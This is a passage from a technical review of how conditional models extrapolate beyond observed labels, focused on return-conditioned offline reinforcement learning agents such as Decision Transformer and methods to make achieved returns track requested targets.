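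Monotonicity is a fairly weak restriction. If achieved quality never falls as the label rises, a request for 1.0 does at least as well as a request for 0.8. This rules out a falling response curve, the most worrying kind, but the curve could still rise or level off. In the two-dimensional example, if quality also never rises with difficulty, the result at (0.8, 0.8) must lie between the results at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 0 and 1, so monotonicity barely constrains it.

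A limit on the slope gives numerical bounds. Suppose two models agree at a point x* in the data and have slopes of at most L₁ and L₂. King and Zeng prove that their predictions at a new point x differ by at most

(L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x* to x).

If both slopes are at most 1 in magnitude and the models agree at a label of 0.8, they can differ by up to 0.4 at a label of 1.0. This is an upper bound on how much the answer could depend on the choice of model, and two particular models may differ much less.

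A stronger assumption is that the model's error is a polynomial of limited degree. Wei and colleagues can then compute the worst ratio of squared error at the target to mean squared error in the observed range, without any outcomes from the extrapolation region. For labels spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and a target of 1.0, this ratio is 7.75 if the error is linear, 49 if it is quadratic and 317 if it is cubic. In those three cases, a model with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in the observed range could be wrong by up to 0.03, 0.07 and 0.18 at 1.0.

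Wei and colleagues tested several methods on five physical systems that change abruptly at a critical point, such as a magnet that loses its magnetism when heated. They trained each model on one side of the critical point and tested it on the other. Polynomials and kernel methods, which build predictions from a family of smooth functions, recovered the main structure on the far side in all five systems. The neural networks did not, although one had the lowest numerical error for one system, a heated fluid. For the polynomials and one of the kernel methods, error grew as a power of the distance from the training data. For two of the systems, including the magnet, physical theory gives reasons to expect a low-degree polynomial near the critical point. For the other three, Wei and colleagues had to assume that such a polynomial would be a good approximation. No comparable theory describes how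 a language model responds to a quality label.

Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, assumes that y = g(x + η), where the noise η is added before the function g is applied. Most regressions instead add the noise afterward, so that y = g(x) + η. Suppose that summaries labeled 8 come from readers whose standards range from 7 to 9. Under engression's assumption, some of those summaries show what a standard of 9 produces, even though no label is above 8. If g is increasing, the 90th percentile of y at label x equals g(x + η₉₀), where η₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the noise. The spread of outcomes at the best observed label therefore provides information about higher labels, which is why engression learns the full distribution of outcomes at each label and not only the average.

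The noise also limits how far this works. If it never exceeds 1, labels up to 8 provide information about g up to 9 and none about 10. If the noise comes after g, the best outcomes at label 8 are due to chance. Users can partly check whether the noise comes before g by looking at the observed range, because noise that enters before g makes outcomes vary more where g is steep.

Another possible assumption is that the function is analytic, which means that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Exact knowledge of such a function on an interval determines it beyond the interval too. With noisy data this is unstable, because a tiny error inside the interval can correspond to a large one outside. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, worked out how far stable extrapolation can reach. Their training inputs lie between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. If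 the test inputs lie between −ω and ω, the main condition is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

B is smaller for functions that are smoother in their inputs, and ε is a fixed allowance for how irregular the function may be. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. With m training examples and no noise, the error falls roughly as m^(1 − 1/p), or as 1/m when p = 1/2.

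Suppose the observed labels run from 0 to 0.8. Rescaling them to the interval from −1 to 1 puts 0.9 at 1.25 and 1.0 at 1.5. With p = 1/2, B must be below ε/7 to reach 0.9 and below ε/17 to reach 1.0. A target of 1.0 therefore requires a much smoother function than a target of 0.9, even though it is only 0.1 further away.

With many inputs, Adcock and colleagues found that the reach of extrapolation can grow without limit along inputs that matter less and less. This is of little help with a quality label, which is supposed to matter. Their guarantee for neural networks also covers only a specially constructed family, although in an experiment an ordinary network became more accurate outside its training region as the data grew. They assume that the response curve is analytic, which excludes a curve that rises in a straight line to 0.8 and then abruptly levels off. We cannot tell from data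 that stop at 0.8 whether this assumption is justified.

Extreme value theory, which Engelke and colleagues review, addresses the related question of how high scores can go. Under fairly weak conditions, the chance that a score above a high threshold u also exceeds x is about

(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where researchers estimate σ and γ from the highest scores. If γ is negative, scores have an upper limit at u − σ/γ. For example, a threshold of 7 with σ = 1 and γ = −0.5 gives a limit of 9. Under the process that produced the data, a score of 10 would then be impossible.

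### Accurate predictions with the wrong response

In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) compared flexible models with ones constrained by theory. They wanted to predict how much fuel cargo ships use and how that would change if the ships slowed down. They combined hourly ship-tracking data with the annual fuel consumption that ships reported under EU rules.

The standard engineering calculation assumes that engine power rises with the cube of speed. A slower ship takes longer to cover the same distance, so its fuel use for a voyage is proportional to the square of its speed. Sailing 10% slower should save about 19% of the main engine's fuel.

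For dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as grain or ore, the engineering calculation overestimated total fuel use in 2021 by 6.5%. The machine-learning models were within a few percent, but their predictions barely changed when Kasahara and colleagues altered the ships' speed. This reversed the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The savings in fuel and carbon from sailing more slowly outweighed the cost of longer voyages in the engineering model, but not in the machine-learning models.

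Two simple models did well on both counts. One multiplied the engineering calculation by a constant to correct its overall level. The other estimated the engineering formula from the data, while requiring that engine efficiency peak at the load the engine was designed for. Kasahara and colleagues also built hybrids, in which machine learning corrected the level of fuel use without taking speed or anything derived from it as an input. The correction therefore could not weaken the engineering part's response to speed.

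The engineering calculation used as the standard for the right response may itself be inaccurate. Adland and colleagues (2020), cited by Kasahara and colleagues, found that the cube law holds near a ship's design speed but that fuel use responds less to speed changes at the speeds ships usually sail. A nearly flat response would still be hard to reconcile with the physics.

Extrapolation explained only a modest part of the flat response, and measures of distance from the training data did not reliably identify the models that failed. A conditional model could fail in the same way if it predicts held-out outputs well from the task alone and hardly uses the quality label. Its prediction error would be low, and only varying the label while keeping the task fixed would reveal the problem.

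## Return-conditioned agents asked to beat their data

For an agent that plays a game or controls a simulated robot, the label is a target return, which is easy to vary while keeping the task fixed. Researchers can set a target, let the agent run and add up the rewards it collects. These rewards come from the environment, so the test doesn't need a scoring model that might itself be extrapolating.

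Most of these agents come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts without practising. Behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the recordings, tends to reproduce their average quality. A return-conditioned policy also imitates them, but it receives the return that followed each action as a quality label.

### How training and prompting work

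Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced the best-known agent of this kind. They label every step of a recorded episode with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If the rewards are 2, 0 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. Each episode becomes a sequence of returns-to-go g, states s and actions a:

(g₁, s₁, a₁, g₂, s₂, a₂, …).

A transformer learns to predict each recorded action from what comes before it in a window of usually 20 to 50 steps. When the actions control a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The loss only measures imitation, so training doesn't test whether the agent would achieve the return on the label.

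When the agent runs, the future rewards needed to compute the return-to-go aren't known yet, so the user sets its first value, g₁, as the target. The network outputs an action, the environment produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target to get the next return-to-go. These steps repeat until the episode ends. For example, if the target is 5 and the first reward is 2, the next return-to-go is 3. If the agent collects exactly the requested return, the remaining target reaches zero.

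When the target is unreachable, the return-to-go (the requested return minus the reward collected so far) can move further from the training data as the episode goes on. Suppose the user requests 1,000 and the agent collects 300. In the last steps the return-to-go is still about 700, whereas in the recordings it shrinks to the size of the final reward.

RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), which Emmons and colleagues published later in 2021, is simpler. It uses an ordinary feed-forward network whose only inputs are the current state and the average reward per step that the agent still has to collect,

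ω = g / (number of steps remaining).

A target return of 5,000 over 1,000 steps starts with a label of 5, the average return needed per step. If the agent has collected only 2,000 by the halfway point, it needs 3,000 in the remaining 500 steps, so the label rises to 6. Falling behind therefore raises the label, which may leave the observed range even if the original target was inside it.

### The Atari results of 2021

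Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on four Atari games, using 500,000 steps per game recorded during another agent's training. They reported that Decision Transformer was "sometimes capable of extrapolation" and gave Seaquest as their example. The table shows its targets and average scores, along with the average scores of the same network trained without returns.

| Game | Best return in the data (approx.) | Target | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning |
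|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 90 | 77 | 41 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Qbert | 500 | 2,500 | 2,216 | 2,464 |
| Seaquest | 290 | 1,450 | 1,129 | 969 |

Decision Transformer's reported scores were about 3.9 times the best recorded return on Seaquest and 4.4 times on Qbert. But behaviour cloning, which has no target return, also far exceeded both maxima, and it outscored Decision Transformer on Qbert. The extreme target therefore explains little of the excess. On Seaquest it may have added about 160 points, similar to the variation between training runs.

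The agents appear to beat the best recorded run by a factor of three to five, which would be strange for imitation. A difference in units may explain it. Atari researchers often clip each reward to −1, 0 or 1, so a hit worth 20 points counts as 1. Lee, Nachum and colleagues, who later trained a single Decision Transformer on 41 Atari games, plotted the returns in the same replay collection using clipped rewards. Their scales run to about 300 for Seaquest and 100 for Breakout, close to the maxima of 290 and 90 in the table. If those maxima count clipped rewards while the agents' scores count game points, the agents may not have beaten their data.

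There is better evidence that return labels help inside the observed range. In *Sequence Modeling is a Robust Contender for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) sorted recordings of simulated robots by return and trained agents on the best 5%, the best 20% and so on. As they added lower-return recordings, Decision Transformer never got worse, while behaviour cloning got much worse. The label evidently helps the network distinguish good behaviour from bad.

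Asking for a high return may only make an agent imitate the best recordings in its data. Chen and colleagues also trained a behaviour cloning agent on only the best 10% of the recordings. With plentiful data, it scored 56.7 on average across eight robot datasets, about the same as the 56.1 Decision Transformer scored when asked for a high return.

### Sweeping the target past the best recorded run

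Nguyen, Zheng and Grover measured the response curve directly in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used simulated bodies that earn reward mainly by moving forward, called hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. The benchmark has three datasets for each body:

- The medium dataset comes from a single, partly trained policy with about a third of an expert's performance.
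- The medium-replay dataset contains the attempts recorded while training a policy to that level, so most of its returns are low.
- The medium-expert dataset combines medium and expert recordings in equal parts.

Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

On walker2d's medium-replay data, RvS's return followed the target up to about the best recorded return, then dropped sharply. It fell less on the other two datasets, which contain more good runs. Decision Transformer's return levelled off on all three.

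Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was stable because it could ignore the target. A transformer's attention layers combine information from tokens, the separate items in its input, using weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Decision Transformer receives the return-to-go and the state as separate tokens, so it can give the return token almost no weight and still predict a sensible action from the states. In RvS, the label and the state enter the same layer together, so an extreme label can distort everything computed from the state.

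To test this explanation, they joined each return-to-go and state into one token, so that attention could not drop the return without also dropping the state. Averaged over ten training runs, this version's performance depended strongly on the target return and degraded quickly once the target left the observed range. This version was still a transformer, so the architecture alone did not explain the original model's stability.

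The joined network could have learned to cancel out the return, but this would have raised the training loss, because the return helps to predict actions in mixed recordings. The experiment is good evidence that Decision Transformer levels off because the target stops affecting its actions.

### Training an agent to level off

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a fix with two parts. The first, trajectory weighting, makes training sample good runs more often. It sorts the runs into 20 bins by return and draws from a bin with probability proportional to

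f / (f + λ) × exp(−(best return − average return in the bin) / κ).

Here f is the fraction of all runs in the bin, λ is 0.01, and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. Suppose one bin holds 20% of the runs, with returns averaging 2κ below the best, and another holds 1% of the runs, with returns very close to the best. Their weights are about 0.13 and 0.50. The weighted version therefore draws from the small bin almost four times as often as from the large one, which ordinary sampling would draw from 20 times as often as the small one.

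The second part, conservative regularization, applies to the runs in the top 5% by return. During training, it adds a random amount to their returns-to-go, enough to make the initial target at least as high as the best return in the data, and penalises the network for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones. With the settings used for the robots, these artificial targets extend up to about 3,460 reward units above the best return. The loss therefore trains the network to act as in the best recorded runs when its target is above the observed range. Decision Transformer also plateaued there, but its training objective did not require it to.

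Nguyen and colleagues set every target to the expert's return and averaged the scores over nine datasets. They also tried training on only the top 10% of runs.

| Version of RvS | Average score | Halfcheetah, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | −0.4 |
| Trajectory weighting only | 61.7 | −0.8 |
| Conservative regularization only | 73.1 | 36.8 |
| Both | 76.5 | 40.4 |
| Top 10% of runs only | 56.5 | −0.1 |
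| Top 10% with regularization | 71.8 | 35.7 |

Regularization accounted for most of the improvement. Weighting alone lowered average performance because the agent still collapsed at high targets, but it helped once regularization prevented that. Filtering the data had the same weakness, since an agent trained only on good runs can still fail when the target return is higher than any of theirs.

More than 60% of the total gain came from the medium and medium-replay datasets for halfcheetah, where the original RvS scored 16.2 and −0.4. On medium-replay, the repaired agent scored 40.4, almost the same as the 40.6 behaviour cloning scored by imitating the best tenth of those recordings. The fix therefore recovered performance that the original agent had lost because of the extreme target. It also raised Decision Transformer's average from 66.7 to 71.9, mainly through gains on the medium-replay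 data.

The original RvS scored poorly partly because of the choice of target return. Emmons and colleagues had tuned the target for each environment and reported higher scores. Nguyen and colleagues object that tuning requires test runs in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

They also ran the agents in mazes where the return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A user who wants success requests 1, the highest possible return. Regularization left the average success rate at about 18%, while weighting raised it to 29%. This fits the idea that regularization protects against extreme labels and does little else.

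Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their fix does not reach the ideal, where the return keeps rising with the target, and they leave open whether that is possible. An appendix reports returns on Qbert and Seaquest far above the best in the data, but it uses the same maxima as the 2021 experiments, so the same doubt about units applies. On Seaquest, the repaired agent scored 1.4% of a professional player's result, while behaviour cloning, which had no target, scored 2.1%.

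### Clipping the target or sampling a plausible one

The simplest way to avoid extreme requests is to clip the target at the best recorded return. Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS on walker2d with targets of 0.8 and 1.0 times that maximum, and one and two times the expert's return. The maximum was the best target on the medium-replay and medium-expert data. On the medium data, 0.8 times the maximum was best, so clipping at the maximum would have set the target too high. With their fix, an agent given the expert's return matched or beat RvS at its best target on all three datasets.

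The best recorded return can be a poor target because very few runs come near it, which leaves the network few examples to learn from. Return coverage, the probability of the requested return in the training data, measures this better than the maximum does. Clipping also applies only to the initial target. If an RvS agent then earns less reward than planned, the average reward it needs per remaining step can still rise above anything in the data.

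Lee and colleagues let their Multi-Game Decision Transformer propose its own targets. At each step, the network first predicts a probability for every return-to-go from −20 to 100, given what is on the screen and what has happened so far. The program then shifts these probabilities towards high returns:

new log-probability = log p(R) + 10 × (R + 20) / 120, up to a constant.

The program samples a return from the new distribution, and the network chooses an action suited to that return. At the next step, it samples a new return instead of subtracting the reward from a fixed target.

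Under this formula, every 12 points of return multiply the probability by e, or about 2.7. Suppose the network gives a return of 36 a probability 100 times that of 60. The bonus raises the probability of 60 relative to 36 by a factor of about 7.4, but 36 is still more than 13 times as likely. If the two had been equally likely at first, 60 would now be about 7.4 times as likely as 36. The target is therefore high only when the network's prediction makes a high return plausible in the current situation. Lee and colleagues also discard the least likely returns before sampling. A simpler method, which draws 128 returns from the network's own prediction and keeps the highest, worked similarly well.

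The largest version of this agent outscored behaviour cloning with the same architecture on 35 of the 41 training games. On Seaquest, it scored 5,174, compared with 1,176 for behaviour cloning. A return label can therefore improve behaviour substantially when the requested return is realistic. The method is not used to target returns above the best recorded one, because the network assigns very low probabilities to returns absent from its training data.

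Chen and colleagues had used a similar method on the toy problem of finding short routes through a network of 20 points. The training data were 1,000 random walks, and each step reduced the return by one. The transformer predicted its own returns, and the program favoured those that corresponded to shorter routes. The resulting routes were close to the shortest possible. Most followed a stretch of some recorded walk, but 15.8% were new routes made from pieces of different walks. Combining pieces can beat the data modestly, since a new route can be shorter than any recorded one from the same starting point. It doesn't require a label beyond the observed range, because short remaining distances occur in the data near the goal.

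### Agents that hardly respond to their target

Ignoring an extreme target can be useful, but later studies found that Decision Transformer often makes little use of ordinary targets too. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained it on medium-replay recordings of the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The agent collected reward at a nearly constant rate whatever the target, and the return-to-go ended far below zero. The first attention layer put most of its weight on the states and very little on the returns. These attention weights are more direct evidence for the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues tested by joining the tokens.

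Chen and colleagues had found a high correlation between target and achieved returns on every task they plotted. The difference depends partly on the data. Tanaka and colleagues measured the average gap between target and achieved return on a scale where 0 is the lowest target and 100 the highest. For Decision Transformer on halfcheetah, the gap was 7.2 with the medium-replay data and 36.9 with the medium data. The medium-replay runs come from every stage of a policy's training, so their returns vary and help predict the actions. The medium runs all come from one policy, and their returns are so similar that a network can imitate the actions almost as well without the return label.

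Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) changes the architecture to give the target return more influence. It separates the returns from the states and actions, then combines them through two components. One applies attention only to the returns, so none of its attention weight can go to states. The other uses the current return-to-go to scale and shift the features of the current state and action. Each component helped when tested separately.

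Across twelve robot datasets, the average gap fell from 19.5 with Decision Transformer to 10.8 with RADT. It fell from 23.2 to 3.5 on the ant medium-replay data but hardly changed, at 36.3, on the halfcheetah medium data, presumably because a better architecture cannot add information missing from the labels.

The seven targets in each of these tests were spread between the bottom 5% and top 5% of recorded returns, so none exceeded the best recorded return. Accuracy inside that range is weak evidence of accuracy at higher targets. The joined-token transformer also responded strongly to its target, but it failed once the target was outside the observed range.

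### Requiring estimated value to rise with the target

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, changed what the agent learns from a higher target. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a second network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. If π(s, g) is the agent's action for a return-to-go of g, training should satisfy

∂Q(s, π(s, g)) / ∂g ≥ 0.

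Raising the target should never lead to an action with a lower estimated value. This is the monotonicity assumption again, except that here the model is trained to satisfy it, and only for estimated value.

Training shifts the returns-to-go by a random amount and compares the estimated values of the two resulting actions. The loss includes a penalty only if the target and the estimate move in opposite directions, and the penalty equals the size of the difference between the two estimates. Yang and Zhang also tried rewarding the agent for widening the gap when the order was correct. On the medium data, this reduced hopper's score from 102.5 to 42.9 and walker2d's from 95.1 to 14.3. They suggest that the reward pushed actions into regions where the value estimates were unreliable.

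The value network trains alongside the agent. Its estimate of what follows an action is based on the next action the agent would choose if given a higher target. With no increase in the target, the estimates mostly reflect the average behaviour in the recordings, but with a large increase they approach the value of the best behaviour that can be assembled from recorded actions. Too large an increase can make training unstable, so Yang and Zhang set its size separately for each dataset.

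The random shifts to the target are large, with a standard deviation of 15,000 reward units for halfcheetah, where an expert's return is about 12,000. Training therefore regularly includes labels above any recorded return, as it did with conservative regularization. For these labels, conservative regularization trains the agent to copy the best recorded runs, while Q-ALIGN DT trains it to choose an action with at least as high an estimated value.

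Yang and Zhang prove that, with a fixed value network and data that include every action in every state, a sufficiently high target makes the agent choose the action with the highest estimated value. The quality of that choice therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimates. On the medium hopper dataset, estimated values and actual returns had a rank correlation of 0.94. On one of the maze datasets the correlation was 0.26, and Q-ALIGN DT succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 84% for an older method that relies on value estimates and has no target.

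On the nine robot datasets, Q-ALIGN DT raised the average score from 76.2 for Decision Transformer to 95.2. Yang and Zhang also measured the root-mean-square error between each agent's target and achieved scores. It averaged 21.4 for Decision Transformer, 18.6 for RADT and 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT. Most of the improvement came from the new penalty, which reduced the error to 12.8 on its own. An extra convolution layer, which combines information from neighbouring steps, reduced it to 19.3 on its own.

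These tests did go past the observed range on some datasets, because the targets ran from roughly random to expert performance even for the medium datasets, which contain no expert runs. On the medium data for halfcheetah, Decision Transformer scored 42.6 with an error of 29.2. An agent that scored 42.6 at every target from 0 to 100 would have an error of 29.8, so Decision Transformer's score must have barely changed with the target.

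Q-ALIGN DT scored 65.3 on the same data, with an error of 12.4. An agent that matched every target up to 65.3 and then levelled off would have an error of 11.8. The reported figures are therefore consistent with an agent that matches targets almost exactly up to about 65 and stays at that score for higher targets, even when the target is 100.

A score of 65.3 probably exceeds every run in that dataset. Yang and Zhang give only one maximum for each simulated body, so their figures cannot confirm this. But the medium recordings come from a single policy, and Chen and colleagues scored about 43 whether they imitated all of the recordings or only the best tenth, so a recorded run near 65 is unlikely. On the medium-replay data, Q-ALIGN DT scored 57.1, while imitating the best tenth gave 40.8.

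The return label alone did not produce this gain. Without the new penalty, the score on the medium data fell to 42.8, almost exactly Decision Transformer's score. Two other transformers that use value estimates, QT and QCS, scored 51.4 and 59.0 on the same data, although they followed their targets about as poorly as Decision Transformer. Value estimates can identify the better actions within mediocre runs, and an agent that combines those actions can do better than any single run. The target then determines how much of that improvement the agent uses.

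## Small decision problems that show when a high target is safe

When an agent on a robot benchmark misses its target, the network may have failed to use the target, extrapolated badly or been trained on too few good runs. In a problem with only a few states and actions, we can calculate what a perfectly trained return-conditioned policy would do, so any failure comes from the method itself. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) used such problems to work out when asking for a high return produces one.

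Let β(a | s) be the behaviour policy, the probability that the recordings contain action a in state s. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training makes the return-conditioned policy equal to P(a | s, g), where g is the return. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

The policy reweights the recorded behaviour towards actions that the requested return followed more often than usual. Suppose 80% of the recorded turns are left and 20% are right, and a return of 10 followed 5% of the left turns and 40% of the right turns. Overall, 12% of the episodes returned 10. An agent asked for a return of 10 then goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.12, or one third, and right with probability two thirds.

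If the requested return never occurred after state s in the data, as is true for any target beyond the observed range, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the policy is undefined.

### A guarantee that depends on coverage

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' first theorem concerns episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and H. It makes three assumptions:

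- **Return coverage:** from every initial state, the requested return has a probability of at least α in the recorded data.
- **Near-deterministic dynamics:** each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the outcome differs from these with probability at most ε.
- **Consistent targets:** the program subtracts each reward from the target, as Decision Transformer does.

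Under these assumptions,

average target − average achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is zero and the agent achieves its target for any α above zero, because a sequence of actions that once earned a return will earn it again.

A little randomness weakens the guarantee quickly. With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the agent could fall short by up to 1.2. If α is 0.01, the bound rises to 10.2, more than the highest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Past the observed range, α is zero and the bound is infinite, so a request might still succeed, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

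Coverage also matters when training is imperfect. A second theorem bounds the resulting loss of return by

(C/α) H² √(2L).

L measures how far the learned policy is from the ideal one on the recorded data, and C limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the recordings do. If coverage falls by a factor of 10, L has to fall by a factor of 100 to keep the same bound, which could take 10,000 times as many episodes in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis. These are worst-case figures.

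### Choosing a lucky action over a good one

In one example, an agent makes a single choice. With ε = 0.01, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, while the gamble gives a reward of 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. Each action appears in half of the recordings.

Suppose a user asks for a return of 1. Only the gamble has ever returned 1, so the formula gives the safe action a probability of zero. The agent always gambles and earns 0.01 on average, whereas imitating the recordings without a target would earn 0.5.

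The target of 1 is inside the observed range, so clipping targets at the best recorded return would not help. A target of 0.99 would help, but the user would have to know that the returns of 1 were luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem that, in a random environment, a high target favours actions whose returns have a high upper tail, even though their average return may not be high.

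Sometimes no target makes the agent reliably choose the better action. Suppose every return is 0 or 1, the good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad action 1%, but the recordings contain the good action only 1% of the time. Successes in the recordings then come equally often from both actions, so an agent asked for a return of 1 chooses between them at random. It succeeds half the time, which is still far better than the success rate of about 2% in the recordings.

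*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that whenever every episode either succeeds or fails, exactly imitating the actions from successful episodes never lowers the success rate. But the improvement can be tiny. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

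Russo's guarantee applies to the success rate, however success is defined. In the gamble example, success means a return of 1. The success rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, but the average return falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Russo warns that setting a threshold on the return can create this kind of mismatch with the true objective.

### When good episodes are too rare

High targets can also fail in a deterministic environment, because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first enters one of two rooms. The right action gives a reward of 1 per step in the rich room and 0.5 in the poor room, and a wrong action ends the rewards. The behaviour policy takes the right action 10% of the time in the rich room and 50% in the poor one.

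A return of k requires k right actions in the rich room or 2k in the poor room. Apart from constant factors, its probability is 0.1^k in the rich room and 0.25^k in the poor room. A return of 5 is therefore almost 100 times as common in the poor room, so an agent asked for 5 will nearly always go there.

The agent prefers the rich room only when given a target above H/2, which it cannot reach in the poor room. Fewer than one in 10^(H/2) recorded episodes has a return that high. For episodes of 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion.

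In any realistic dataset, the useful targets are therefore beyond the observed range. Within that range, each extra unit of return multiplies the odds in favour of the poor room by 2.5, so a network that continued this trend would give the wrong choice an ever higher probability as the target rose.

Dynamic programming avoids the problem by estimating the value of individual steps and combining them. It only requires enough examples of the right action in the rich room to estimate that action's reward, and these occur in about 5% of the recorded episodes if the episodes enter each room equally often.

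Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect of coverage with a simulated point that moved around a plane. The recordings were random walks that drifted towards one corner, while the goal was in the centre. When the reward rose smoothly near the goal, return-conditioned agents did well. They struggled when only the goal gave a reward. When a larger ring of penalties surrounded the goal, few if any recordings had a positive return, and the agents did not learn to achieve one.

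### Joining parts of different episodes

An offline agent can outperform its data by stitching, which means joining good parts of different episodes. Return-conditioned policies generally can't do this, because their labels describe whole episodes.

Suppose that in some recordings an agent starts in state A, moves to state C half the time, and always takes the bad action there, which gives no reward. In other recordings the agent starts in state B, moves to C, and takes the good action, which gives a reward of 1. The best plan from A is to move to C and take the good action, but no recording shows the agent doing this from A.

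A return of 1 never followed A in the data, so the agent has no examples of that target from A. If the user asks for 0, the agent moves to C half the time and then takes the bad action, because its target is still 0. Dynamic programming finds the plan that earns 1 because C can lead to a reward of 1, which makes moving to C worth 1.

A neural network might still generalise from the target of 1 at B to the same target at A. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with the moving point, using recordings in which no episode from the starting area reached the goal. RvS, whose input is only the current state and the target, did almost as well as dynamic programming when most recordings from that area led towards useful states. Decision Transformer failed because its input also includes the earlier steps, and every recording that began with those steps missed the goal.

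When they added recordings that led away from the goal, RvS failed too. They concluded that in the easier case it had followed the usual behaviour until it reached states where its target was familiar, and that the out-of-range target had not made it stitch.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the assumption of consistent targets. At every step, its method, R²CSL, sets the target to the highest return that any recording achieved from the current state. In the example, the target is 0 at A but rises to 1 at C, so the agent now takes the good action whenever it reaches C, which is half the time.

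Liu and colleagues make the agent always choose C by changing the labels before training. For each step, they add the reward to the best return recorded from the next state, and replace the old label with the sum if the sum is higher. Moving from A to C now has a label of 1, and an agent asked for 1 at A will always do it. In a deterministic environment, H − 1 rounds of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. This is close to dynamic programming, because information about rewards travels backwards one step at a time.

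R²CSL can therefore beat every recorded episode without a target outside the relabelled data. In practice, it has to estimate the best return from each state, high enough to pick out rare good episodes. In a simple maze where 10% of the recorded episodes reached the goal, aiming for the 95th percentile of returns worked, but the 85th did not. When only 1% reached it, the 99th percentile worked, but the 90th did not.

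On nine robot datasets, RvS averaged 58 with the best of three fixed targets and 67 with R²CSL, which used a single round of target selection without relabelling. Decision Transformer improved only from 75 to 76. On two medium-sized mazes, neither version of R²CSL succeeded in more than 4% of attempts, so the theoretical ability to stitch had little practical effect there on its own. Adding value estimates from dynamic programming raised the success rate to about 50% on the one maze where Liu and colleagues tested them.

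R²CSL does not solve the problem of luck, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the gamble example, the highest recorded return is 1, so R²CSL would use 1 as its target and choose the gamble every time.

### Labelling only what the agent controls

A different remedy removes luck from the labels. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A third action is also a losing gamble. The recordings contain all three equally often. Among episodes that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third the first gamble, so an agent asked for 1 earns

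(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would not change this result. Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes, in three steps:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. It learns to make the clusters informative about the agent's actions but useless for predicting how the environment responds to them.
2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
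3. A return-conditioned policy trains with these averages as its labels.

In the example, each cluster would contain one action, and the first gamble would have a label of −2.5 whether it won or lost. Only the safe action would have a label of 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy reliably achieves a target if and only if the label provides no extra information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the ordinary return-conditioned agent won about 60% of games and ESPER won about 80%. Training the ordinary agent on twenty times as much data, 5 million frames, did not improve it. ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and its clustering step can be unstable.

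Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards themselves. It can also blend two different behaviours that happen to have the same average return. Their own method learns a label z that summarises what happens later in the episode, subject to two constraints:

I(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and I(next state; z | history, action) = 0.

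I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing z doesn't help predict the other quantity. So the label can record that the agent gambled, but not whether the gamble succeeded. Another network estimates the average return for each z. When the agent runs, the program samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested the problem where the good action is rare in the recordings and no target return works. With 1,000 samples, their agent came close to the best possible result, while the return-conditioned agent still chose at random. They prove that the achieved return equals the estimate for z if training is perfect and the environment behaves as it did in the recordings. They acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching.

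Both proofs cover only labels that occur in the data. Removing luck makes the observed range more realistic, because its upper end becomes the best average return instead of the luckiest one, but it guarantees nothing for targets above that range.

If agents can practise a little, users can measure how achieved returns change with the target. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, condition an agent on both a target reward and a target safety cost. Under coverage and near-determinism assumptions, they show that the gap between target and achieved returns is approximately a small bias plus a smooth random function that shrinks as the dataset grows.

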